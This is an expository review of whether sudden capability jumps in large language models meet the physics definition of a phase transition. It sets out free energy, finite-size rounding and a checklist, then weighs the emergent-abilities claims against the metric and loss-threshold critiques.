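# Phase transitions and emergence: whether sudden gains in language-model capability meet the physical definition

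## What physics requires of a phase transition

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. Their test scores usually improve as developers increase their scale: the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation spent on training. On some tests, though, the score stays near the bottom across a range of model sizes and then rises steeply. In one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the answers right, a model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and a model with 175 billion got 80 per cent. A capability jump is a steep rise of this kind, whatever its cause. Researchers often liken capability jumps to phase transitions such as the boiling of water, and often call them emergent. In machine learning, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody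 could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, trace this usage to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. In physics, emergence is a reorganisation of a system that allows a new, simpler description which still predicts its behaviour. The equations of fluid flow, for example, predict the motion of water without tracking its molecules. Krakauer and colleagues point out that emergence in this physical sense need not be sudden. There are therefore three separate questions about a jump: whether it is real, whether it is a phase transition and whether it is emergence.

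Jumps also occur within a single training run as the number of training steps grows. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later answers correctly on examples outside that data. Two runs of the same program can differ in their seed, the random number that sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training data.

### Free energy

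Physicists define a phase transition using the free energy, which they calculate from a system's microstates. A microstate is a complete specification of the system's smallest details. For a pot of water, it lists the position and velocity of every molecule. Physicists often represent a magnet with the simplified Ising model, in which each site of a lattice has a spin of +1 or −1 and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. A microstate of this model lists the value of every spin, so a lattice of N spins has 2^N microstates.

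A system in contact with surroundings at temperature T wanders among its microstates, and spends more time in some than in others. Statistical mechanics gives each microstate c, with energy E(c), a weight of exp(−E(c)/T). The sum of all the weights is the partition function, Z, and the probability of any one microstate is its weight divided by Z. The free energy is minus the logarithm of that sum:

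F = −ln Z

This form expresses energy in units of the temperature. Physicists more often multiply by T, as Kadanoff (2009) does in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, but the factor doesn't affect what follows.

The sum can also cover only some of the microstates, such as those in which the water is liquid. Liquid and vapour then each have their own free energy, and the phase with the lower free energy has the larger share of the total weight. A group of microstates can have the larger share because its members have low energy or because there are very many of them. As the temperature rises, energy matters less and the number of microstates matters more.

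Bhattacharjee, in *Critical Phenomena*, a set of lectures from 2000, gives a toy magnet that reduces this competition to two terms. The magnet has two ordered microstates of zero energy (all spins up, all spins down) and 2^N disordered microstates, each with energy Nε. If q stands for exp(−ε/T), every disordered microstate has weight q^N, so

Z = 2 + (2q)^N

When 2q is below 1, the second term approaches zero as N grows, and the magnet is almost always ordered. When 2q is above 1, the second term becomes much larger than the first and the magnet is almost always disordered, even though each disordered microstate is far less likely than an ordered one. The magnet switches between the two at q = 1/2, which corresponds to a temperature of ε/ln 2.

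The control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies to cause the transition. Here it is temperature, but it can also be pressure for water or an applied magnetic field for a magnet. An order parameter is a measured quantity that takes distinct values in the two phases. For water it can be density, which falls by a factor of roughly 1,600 when water boils at atmospheric pressure. For a magnet it is the magnetisation, the average value of a spin.

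Order parameters are related to the slope of the free energy. Take a single spin in a field of strength h. Its two microstates have weights e^h and e^(−h), so F = −ln(e^h + e^(−h)), and the average spin is minus the derivative of F with respect to h, or tanh h. As the field goes from strongly negative to strongly positive, the average spin rises from −1 to +1 along a smooth S-shaped curve. For water, when the free energy includes the work done against the surrounding pressure, its derivative with respect to pressure is the volume, and its derivative with respect to temperature is minus the entropy, a measure of how many microstates are available. A sudden change in volume or magnetisation is therefore a sudden change in the slope of the free energy.

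### First-order and continuous transitions

Paul Ehrenfest, a theoretical physicist in Leiden, used these slopes to classify phase transitions in 1933, prompted by a puzzle about liquid helium. In 1932 Willem Keesom's group, also in Leiden, had found that helium's specific heat, the heat needed to warm it by one degree, changes abruptly at about 2.19 kelvin, along a curve shaped like the Greek letter lambda. Yet helium took in no latent heat at that point and did not change in volume. Ehrenfest's paper, which Sauer (2016) translates in *A Look Back at the Ehrenfest Classification*, numbers each transition by the order of the lowest derivative of the free energy that jumps. Boiling is first order because entropy and volume, both first derivatives, jump. Ehrenfest classed the transition at the lambda point as second order because he took entropy and volume to be continuous there and the specific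 heat, a second derivative, to jump. The free energy itself cannot jump, since its derivatives, entropy and volume, would then be infinite.

Experimenters could check the scheme's consequences. For an ordinary transition such as boiling, the Clapeyron equation gives the rate at which the boiling pressure rises with temperature as the jump in entropy divided by the jump in volume. At a second-order transition both jumps are zero, so the equation cannot give this rate. Ehrenfest derived a replacement that links the jump in specific heat to the jump in thermal expansion. Keesom had already derived the same relation in another way and found that it agreed with measurements.

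Even so, the classification did not last in its original form, as Jaeger recounts in *The Ehrenfest Classification of Phase Transitions* (1998). In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly, and the solution contained a derivative that grew without bound at the transition, where Ehrenfest's scheme required a finite jump. Experiments in the 1950s showed that helium, the case that had inspired the scheme, behaves in much the same way and so does not fit it either. By the 1970s physicists were increasingly dividing transitions into first-order transitions, where a first derivative of the free energy jumps, and continuous transitions, where the first derivatives are continuous but the free energy is still non-analytic.

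Bhattacharjee defines a phase transition as a point where the free energy or any other thermodynamic property is non-analytic, and treats this as the most general definition available. A function is analytic at a point if it has a Taylor series there that converges to the function nearby. The absolute value of x is not analytic at zero, because it has a kink there. Other functions look smooth but are non-analytic because a higher derivative jumps or goes to infinity.

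One magnet can show both kinds of transition. Below a critical temperature, the spins of a ferromagnet line up with one another even without an applied field. If an experimenter sweeps the field from positive to negative at such a temperature, the magnetisation jumps from one sign to the other as the field passes through zero, which is a first-order transition. The jump shrinks as the temperature rises and vanishes at the critical temperature, where the transition is continuous. If the experimenter removes the field and cools the magnet through the critical temperature, the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, but its curve is not analytic at that temperature.

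Signs of a first-order transition include latent heat and the coexistence of two phases. Because the entropy jumps, water at its boiling point absorbs heat without getting hotter until all of it has turned to steam. The two phases have equal free energies at the transition, so they can exist side by side in equilibrium, as ice and seawater do. Ehrenfest noticed that coexistence seemed impossible at second order and wrote that he wanted to understand the difference better. The modern explanation is that the two phases become identical at the transition point of a continuous transition. The main sign of a continuous transition is that fluctuations grow, and distant parts of the system become correlated until the effects are visible to the naked eye.

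When two phases can coexist, a small region of the new one has to form before it can replace the old one. Converting the region's interior lowers the free energy in proportion to its volume, but the boundary raises it in proportion to its area. In a very small region the boundary has the larger effect, so the region shrinks and disappears. This barrier can hold a system for a long time in a metastable state, one that persists although another is favoured. Pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a tap on the glass starts it freezing, but the ice then melts only at 0 °C. Between the temperature at which it freezes and 0 °C, the water's state depends on whether it was cooled or warmed to get there, an effect called hysteresis.

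Hysteresis is useful evidence of a phase transition but not decisive, because a system whose state depends on its past may just be slow to reach equilibrium. Kadanoff notes that a finite magnet will pass through all its configurations if left for long enough, while a larger one tends to get stuck in a few of them. An ordinary ferromagnet gets stuck in one of two basins, up or down, which correspond to its two phases. A glass can get stuck in any of a great many regions, and physicists disagree about whether an equilibrium transition underlies its behaviour.

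### Why the singularity needs an infinite system

The free energy of a finite system cannot have the kink that the discussion so far has assumed. Kadanoff explains why for a finite Ising model. The partition function Z is a sum of finitely many weights, each an exponential that is analytic in the temperature and the field, so Z is analytic too. Z is also always positive, so taking its logarithm to get the free energy introduces no singularity. A finite system with finite energies therefore has no phase transition at any temperature above zero, however abruptly its properties seem to change. In the later *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011), Kadanoff calls this old result the extended singularity theorem.

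At a 1937 meeting in memory of the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals, the audience could not agree on whether the partition function could explain a sharp phase transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote. According to one account that Kadanoff repeats, Kramers was also the first to point out that the explanation depends on an infinity. An infinite sum of analytic functions need not be analytic. In the limit of infinite system size, called the thermodynamic limit, rounded changes can become true singularities.

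In the 1950s Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang showed how the singularity forms as a system grows toward that limit. Blythe and Evans (2003), in *The Lee-Yang theory of equilibrium and nonequilibrium phase transitions*, explain their method with a system whose energy takes evenly spaced values. Its partition function is a polynomial in z = exp(−ε/T), where ε is the spacing. The coefficients count microstates, so they are all positive, and the polynomial has no zeros at positive real values of z, the only values that a real temperature can produce. Around any physical temperature, the Taylor series of the free energy converges only as far as the nearest zero in the complex plane. As the system grows, the number of zeros increases, and at a phase transition they approach a point on the real axis. The radius of convergence at that point shrinks to zero, and the free energy stops being analytic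 there.

The zeros need not close in as a system grows. If N spins do not interact, their free energy is exactly N times that of one spin, so the magnetisation per spin follows the same smooth curve, tanh h, for any N. Bhattacharjee concludes that interaction between the parts is essential for criticality. But not every kind of interaction produces a transition. Ising found none even in an infinitely long chain of spins, because at any temperature above zero random motion breaks the alignment somewhere, and a single break cuts off everything beyond it. In two or more dimensions, many routes connect any two distant spins, so alignment can survive local breaks and extend across the whole lattice.

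A change that stays smooth however large the system becomes is a crossover. Ehrenfest already knew of possible examples, rounded bumps in the specific heat of some materials, and suggested treating them as something like an "unsharp" phase transition. Physicists today do not count crossovers as phase transitions.

A kettle holds a finite number of molecules, so strictly speaking its water never undergoes a phase transition. Kadanoff accepts this and describes phase transitions as the product of extrapolating the behaviour of large bodies to infinite size. In practice, the extrapolation is excellent for anything the size of a kettle. For a smaller system, its accuracy depends on how quickly the rounding disappears as the system grows, and a simple example gives the rate.

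### Two states that trade places

Suppose a system of N units has two possible states, A and B, with free energies per unit f_A and f_B. Each of these is a perfectly smooth function of the control parameter, and the two curves cross at a critical value. Adding the weights of the two states gives

Z = exp(−N f_A) + exp(−N f_B)

Let x be the distance of the control parameter from its critical value, and suppose that f_A − f_B = x. State A has the lower free energy when x is negative, and B has it when x is positive. The probability of finding the system in B is B's weight divided by Z:

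p_B = 1 / (1 + exp(−N x))

This is the logistic curve, a smooth S. It rises from 10 per cent at x = −ln 9 / N to 90 per cent at x = +ln 9 / N, a width of 2 ln 9 / N, or about 4.4/N. The width is 0.44 with 10 units and 0.0044 with 1,000.

In the simple case where f_A = x/2 and f_B = −x/2, the free energy per unit, f = −(ln Z)/N, has slope 1/2 − p_B. For any finite N, this slope changes smoothly from +1/2 to −1/2 as x increases, so the curve of f has a rounded top. As N goes to infinity, f approaches the smaller of f_A and f_B, and the rounded top becomes a kink at x = 0, where the slope jumps from +1/2 to −1/2. This jump makes the transition first-order, even though f_A and f_B are both smooth.

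The zeros of Z can also be found by hand. Z vanishes when exp(N x) = −1, which happens at the imaginary values x = ±iπ/N, ±3iπ/N and so on. Neighboring zeros are 2π/N apart, and the nearest are π/N from the real axis. Blythe and Evans show that at a first-order transition the density of zeros next to the real axis, divided by N, equals the jump in slope divided by 2π. Here the density is N/(2π), and dividing by N gives 1/(2π), which matches a jump of 1.

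| Number of units, N | Width of the rise from 10 to 90 per cent | Steepest slope of p_B | Distance from the real axis to the nearest zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0044 | 250 | 0.0031 |

Physicists use the same two-term sum for more realistic systems. Bhattacharjee uses it as a general approximation for first-order transitions, with the free energies of the two phases, such as a solid and a liquid, worked out separately. In *Compact QED under scrutiny* (2002), Arnold, Bunk and colleagues apply a version due to Christian Borgs and Roman Kotecký to a simulated theory of electromagnetism on a four-dimensional lattice, to settle a long dispute over the order of its transition. Their version leaves out the free energy of boundaries between the phases and includes a factor for the relative weight of the two phases. Such a factor moves the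 midpoint of the curve by an amount proportional to 1/N without changing its width. The toy magnet has a factor of this kind because it has two ordered states. Its order and disorder are equally likely at q = 0.536 when N is 10 and at q = 0.5003 when N is 1,000, approaching the limit of 0.5.

An S-shaped curve measured at one system size is not evidence of a phase transition. In the two-state system, stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of N makes the curves for all values of N coincide, so the shape contains no information about size. A single spin in a magnetic field has no phase transition, yet its probability of pointing up follows the same logistic curve. A width that shrinks as the system grows does count as evidence. The width shrinks in proportion to 1/N in the two-state system, but settles at a fixed value in a crossover.

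The test works only on a derivative of the free energy per unit, such as the average magnetisation or, in the two-state example, p_B. For the non-interacting spins, the probability that more than half point up also rises more steeply as N grows, over a range of fields that narrows as 1/√N, but only because averages of many independent things are less noisy. The free energy has no singularity. Applying a pass mark to a smooth average can therefore produce what looks like a transition.

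### Reorganisation is not the criterion

The formal criterion for a phase transition is the singularity. Phases of matter usually also differ in internal organisation. For example, molecules sit in a regular lattice in ice but not in liquid water. People who call a capability jump a phase transition often mean a similar change in how the network works inside, but such a change and a singularity don't always occur together.

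Liquid and vapour are the standard example. The line of boiling points on water's phase diagram ends at a critical point, at about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, where liquid and vapour have the same density. Raising the pressure on cold water above the critical value, heating it past 374 °C, returning it to atmospheric pressure and letting it cool to 150 °C turns it into ordinary steam without boiling. Its density changes smoothly the whole way, and the path crosses no singularity. Heating the same water to 150 °C at constant atmospheric pressure would take it through a first-order transition. Whether a change is a phase transition thus depends on the route as well as on the start and end states.

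Kadanoff's diagram of water includes this detour, but he also offers a rule of thumb that seems to conflict with it. His rule is that if a material behaves in qualitatively different ways in two regions of a phase diagram, a phase transition must lie somewhere between them. The rule holds when some quantity is exactly zero in one region and non-zero in the other. Without an applied field, for example, a ferromagnet's magnetisation is exactly zero above the critical temperature and non-zero below it. An analytic function that is zero along a whole interval is zero everywhere, so no analytic curve can connect the zero and non-zero values. Liquid and vapour differ in density only by degree, and the rule does not hold for every path between them.

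Particle physics has a more drastic example. In ordinary matter, quarks are confined inside particles such as protons. At around two trillion degrees, those particles break up into a plasma of quarks and gluons, which carry the force between quarks. The early universe went through the reverse change as it cooled. It is hard to think of a deeper reorganisation, since physicists would describe the matter in terms of different constituents before and after. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues, in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model* (2006), simulated the change in three volumes, the largest about five times the smallest. They tracked a second derivative of the free energy that peaks near the transition temperature. At a first-order transition, the peak's height would have grown in proportion to the volume. It barely changed, so they concluded that the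 transition is a crossover.

A phase transition can also occur without ordering in the usual sense. Bhattacharjee's example is the collapse of a single long polymer, a chain molecule, in a solvent. When the links of the chain repel one another, the chain spreads out, and its size grows roughly as the number of links to the power 3/5. When attraction dominates, the chain curls into a compact ball, and its size grows only as the power 1/3. The change becomes a true transition in the limit of an infinitely long chain, though neither phase has an alignment like that of a magnet's spins. For this reason Bhattacharjee regards an order parameter as often helpful but not strictly necessary.

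### A checklist

For a capability jump to be a phase transition in the physicist's sense, it should be possible to point to each of the following.

1. A defined free energy. There has to be a set of states and a rule that gives each one a weight, so that minus the logarithm of the sum exists. Equilibrium is the usual setting but not the only one. For systems that a constant flow of energy or matter keeps out of equilibrium, Blythe and Evans replace the partition function with the sum that normalises the steady-state probabilities. This has located the transitions correctly in particular models, though they know of no general proof that it must.

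2. A control parameter, which an experimenter can vary while holding other conditions fixed.

3. An order parameter that takes distinct values in the two phases. Ideally it is a derivative of the free energy. A test score may or may not be related to one.

4. A size limit that yields a singularity. Something has to go to infinity while the control parameter stays put, and the free energy per unit has to become non-analytic as it does. The usual choice is the number of particles or lattice sites. With finite systems, the evidence is a rise that keeps narrowing as the size increases.

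5. For a first-order transition, a jump in a first derivative of the free energy, together with coexistence of the two phases or hysteresis between them. A continuous transition has no such jump and has to qualify on the first four items alone.

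## The view that sudden capability gains are phase transitions

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that a large enough increase in quantity can produce behaviour that is different in kind. Jacob Steinhardt (2022) applied the argument to machine learning in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*. In one of his everyday examples, a highway might carry 10,000 cars in 15 minutes but need more than an hour for 20,000. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes.

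Steinhardt departed from this in the same post. He counted four phase transitions in the history of AI, including the fall in storage prices that made learning from data practical. The price of a gigabyte fell from more than $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, which is a large change but not a sharp one. His two most recent examples, grokking and few-shot learning, are closer to what "phase transition" suggests. In few-shot learning, a language model performs a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, without further training.

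A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computation. A month later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can therefore estimate a larger model's loss before they train it, but can still be surprised by its score on a particular task. Their first example was the jump in three-digit addition described in the previous section, which OpenAI's GPT-3 models made between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent (guessing earns 25), and the one with 280 billion scored 60.

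Today's models do far better on all of these tasks, and the curves are now of interest only for their shape. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting performance on a single task to forecasting the weather on a single day, which is harder than forecasting a seasonal average, because a single task is a tiny part of everything a model learns to predict.

### What the 2022 paper claimed

Wei, Tay and colleagues named these jumps "emergent abilities" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022). They adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and traced it back to Anderson. They collected published results on eight few-shot tasks from five model families and plotted the scores against training compute. In each case the scores stayed near random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above chance. They wrote that such a change "is also known as a phase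 transition", meaning a dramatic change in overall behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems.

Proponents' most persuasive example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the problem, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign by scaling to 540 billion parameters, which people who knew the smaller models well had not expected to be enough.

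There is a serious argument for calling sudden capability gains phase transitions. The forces between water molecules vary smoothly with distance, yet water's density changes abruptly at the boiling point because vast numbers of molecules interact. A language model also has billions of simple parts that interact, and training changes each of them in small steps. Its overall loss falls smoothly, much as water's free energy stays continuous through boiling, while one property changes abruptly. If the analogy holds, the abrupt change belongs to the system as a whole and could not be predicted from small models.

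The paper by Wei and colleagues defines no free energy and takes no limit of infinite size, so *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to computer science, overstates when it credits them with having made the idea of a phase transition "concrete and rigorous". For the definition of a phase transition, Wei and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg about thresholds in AI systems. That definition depends on surprise, which plays no part in the physical definition. The toy magnet of the previous section, for example, undergoes a phase transition even though its transition temperature, ε/ln 2, can be calculated in advance.

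The control parameter is also less clear than it looks in the plots. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues mention better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, and conclude that emergence probably depends on many correlated variables. Depending on several variables does not by itself rule out a phase transition, since the boiling point of water also depends on pressure. But an experimenter can hold the pressure fixed while heating water, and very few variables are held fixed when models from different companies are compared.

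### Attempts to make the claim quantitative

Two works from 2025 try to replace the analogy with measurements. *Phase-Transitional Scaling*, listed at that year's NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes each capability by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with an adjustable threshold, where the rise occurs, and an adjustable sharpness. Its abstract reports that tests on 12 capabilities favoured the sigmoid in 47 of 48 comparisons. Data complexity accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in the threshold, and training dynamics account for 76 per cent of the variation in sharpness. The fitted curves predict new results four times as accurately as power laws.

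That would be a useful forecasting tool, and good forecasts count against the idea that jumps are inherently unpredictable. It is weaker as evidence for a phase transition, because a single spin in a magnetic field also follows a sigmoid. In the two-state system, sharpness grows in proportion to size, whereas the abstract ties sharpness to the way a model trains. The abstract offers three physical explanations of the sigmoid: mean-field theory for a finite system, percolation (in which scattered links join up into one connected network) and noise-assisted barrier crossing. A good sigmoid fit does not distinguish between these mechanisms.

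The abstract also reports that curves from different architectures collapse onto one, with 94 per cent of the variance explained. Physicists use curve collapse as evidence of a phase transition, but they stretch each curve by an amount determined by the size of the system. If the stretch is instead fitted separately to each curve, the collapse is little evidence of a transition, because any two logistic curves can be made to coincide by shifting and stretching each one.

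Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition within a single training run. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare to predict the text one character at a time, and repeated the run with five seeds. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters from the model, split the output into words, and marked a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

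Several measures changed together around steps 230 to 250, while the loss curves stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. The model also moved from fragments to whole words, with "y" and "yo" becoming rarer as "you" became common. Hong and Hong take the temporary rise in errors as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier between two states, as in a first-order transition.

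Hong and Hong's main statistical measure needs more caution. They cut the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. The ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events, and they interpret a ratio below 1 as hidden order. But a window can contain at most 21 correct words. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the mean is 21p and the variance is 21p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 − p. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones, even though the only change is that more words are spelled correctly. Hong and Hong report this same pattern and treat it as the signature of the transition.

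The same arithmetic does not explain everything they saw. Near step 240, the ratio for correct words briefly returned toward 1, while a separate measure of distance from the Poisson distribution peaked. These two results and the rise in word length are better evidence that something changed quickly. The two works address similar items on the checklist from the previous section.

| Checklist item | *Phase-Transitional Scaling* | Hong and Hong |
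|---|---|---|
| Free energy | Appeals to mean-field theory, which has one, but reports fits to scores | None |
| Control parameter | A fitted threshold for each capability | Training step |
| Order parameter | Capability score | Word length, vocabulary and word-count statistics |
| Size limit | No reported growth of sharpness with size | One model size |
| Coexistence or hysteresis | Proposes barrier crossing, reports no hysteresis | Infers barrier crossing from a temporary rise in errors, without a hysteresis test |

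Both address the control parameter and the order parameter, but neither establishes the other three items. Hong and Hong list as future work testing whether the transition sharpens with size and whether it is first-order or continuous, and studying what changes inside the network.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) studies truthfulness, which in some tests first falls and then rises as models get larger. It compares data from 63 models with Ginzburg–Landau theory, in which the free energy near a transition is a polynomial in the order parameters. The relationship between capabilities follows the expected form with a correlation of 0.68, which leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Matching a polynomial to the data also falls short of deriving a free energy by summing the weights of a network's states.

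### The measurement objection

This view assumes that the jumps are real. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of them come from how researchers score the models' answers.

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right, a rule called exact match. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the rest, the expected score is p^10. When p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises from 11 per cent to 60 per cent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 0.5, which looks like steady progress. A weaker model with p at 0.5 would score 0.1 per cent on average. It would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and would then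 appear to lack the ability altogether.

The general argument starts from the loss per token, which falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. The probability of a correct token is the exponential of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly. The exact-match score is that probability raised to the power of the answer's length, so the longer the answer, the larger the model must be before the score climbs from near zero.

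GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show how much the choice of metric can matter. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. This is a crude approximation, since many sums have four digits and GPT-3 does not always split numbers into single digits. The first gain, of about 21 points, takes roughly one doubling of the number of parameters, and the second, of 50 points, takes nearly four. Per-digit accuracy therefore rises more slowly with each doubling over the range where the published curve rises sharply.

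Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same answers by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each one, instead of requiring an exact match, and the models then improved smoothly rather than in jumps. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance under exact match. They also produced a jump in vision models, where nobody had reported one. A network's error in reconstructing images fell smoothly as the network grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose steeply.

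Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the reported emergent abilities. Two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that counts only the model's top option, accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tests use those metrics. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests provide more direct evidence, because they disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that the model gives to the options.

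Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they showed that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where a model does not have to get a long string right. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that picking one option also involves a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) extends the point to any test that applies a pass mark to a continuous score.

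### Replies, and thresholds in the loss

One reply is that the harsh metric may be the right one. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and the correct digits don't help a user who needs the total. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on what people want, and they explicitly allow that some abilities may be genuinely abrupt.

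Another reply is to plot scores against training loss instead of model size, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them throughout training on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss performed alike, regardless of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

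Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis for the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability given to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved both before and after the threshold. On four-option questions, a model that always gives all its probability to option A has an average score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has stopped being overconfident. On MMLU and C-Eval, the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

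They make the same point against Schaeffer and colleagues. In the BIG-Bench tests where the Brier score had seemed to remove the jump, they calculate that only the largest model did better than uninformed guessing. The calculation depends on their assumption about how the earlier paper normalised its scores. Still, it exposes a weakness in the original argument, which is that a metric can improve smoothly because it also measures something other than the ability in question.

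*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) later found similar thresholds in a more controlled setting. It trained small models to continue number sequences, some of which had appeared earlier in the same input. Larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to resume an old sequence, but models of every size learned it at about the same loss, 0.065. A related ability began to appear in all of them at a loss slightly above 0.1. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that training runs differing only in their random seed can split into successes and failures, even when performance is measured with a continuous error score.

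In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) trace other jumps to the mix of easy and hard questions in a test. As models grew, performance on the hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell, and then rose again. The two trends cancelled for a while, so the total score stayed flat, then took off when performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict where the total would rise, so the flat part of the curve must have contained information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as an open dispute.

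Of these results, the loss threshold most closely resembles a physical phase transition. Du and colleagues summarise it with a formula in which the score minus chance level is exactly zero above a certain loss and positive below it. Taken literally, the formula describes a singularity like that of a ferromagnet's magnetisation at the critical temperature. The transition would then be continuous rather than a jump, which is consistent with the gradual rise in the measured scores.

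However, the data cannot distinguish a score of exactly zero from one too small to detect. A corner at the threshold that got sharper as models grew would be evidence for a phase transition, but the curves for 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters lie on top of one another. The curve may be smooth at every size, in which case the change is a crossover, or all three models may be so large that the scatter hides any remaining rounding of the corner. Smaller models might separate these possibilities. Du and colleagues trained 28 more models, most of them smaller, but these stayed near chance on the four benchmarks and so provide no evidence about the corner. The loss is also an awkward control parameter because it is an outcome of training that depends on the model's size, and its value changes with the training text and the way that text is split into tokens.

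Testing whether a jump survives a change of metric therefore does not show whether it is a phase transition. The exact-match score p^10 is a polynomial in p, so it introduces no singularity. If p depends analytically on scale, so does the score, however steeply it rises. Changing the metric can make a curve look gentler or steeper, but it cannot change the free energy. A gradual curve does not rule out a phase transition, since the transition may be continuous. A change can also be real by every measure without being a phase transition, as when protons dissolve into quarks and gluons.

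## The case that capability jumps do not qualify

Krakauer and colleagues argue that a sudden rise in a test score, even a real one, is not emergence and only loosely resembles a phase transition. David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. Their objections rest on an older and broader account of emergence than the one in machine learning. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies to their separate argument about intelligence and does not contest these objections.

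### Emergence as coarse-graining

To coarse-grain a system is to replace its many microscopic variables with a few aggregate ones. For a glass of water, fluid dynamics replaces the positions and momenta of about 8 × 10^24 molecules with bulk quantities such as density, pressure and flow speed. Krakauer and colleagues call this an effective theory. Its variables screen off the microscopic details, which means that someone who knows the present flow would gain almost nothing by also learning where each molecule is. If x is the microstate and V the coarse description, then

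P(next V | V, x) = P(next V | V)

Most real cases satisfy this only approximately. Economists forecast recessions from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker, and their forecasts are often wrong.

Krakauer and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers have lost sight of this idea, which requires no abrupt change. Their example is *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) that covers about 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of an ability. The survey's revised version cites the criticism and treats an abrupt curve as neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

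Machine learning defines an emergent ability partly by its unpredictability, which conflicts with the physical sense of emergence, where a coarse-grained variable has to predict well. If a score stays flat across several model sizes and then rises sharply without warning, its earlier values were poor predictors of its later ones, which is a reason to look for a better variable.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

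1. Scaling. Adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality. The system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as at a phase transition, and its new organisation has a new description.
3. Compression. The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases. The system finds a new set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
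5. Generalisation. Abilities that an adaptive system gained on one task help it with others.

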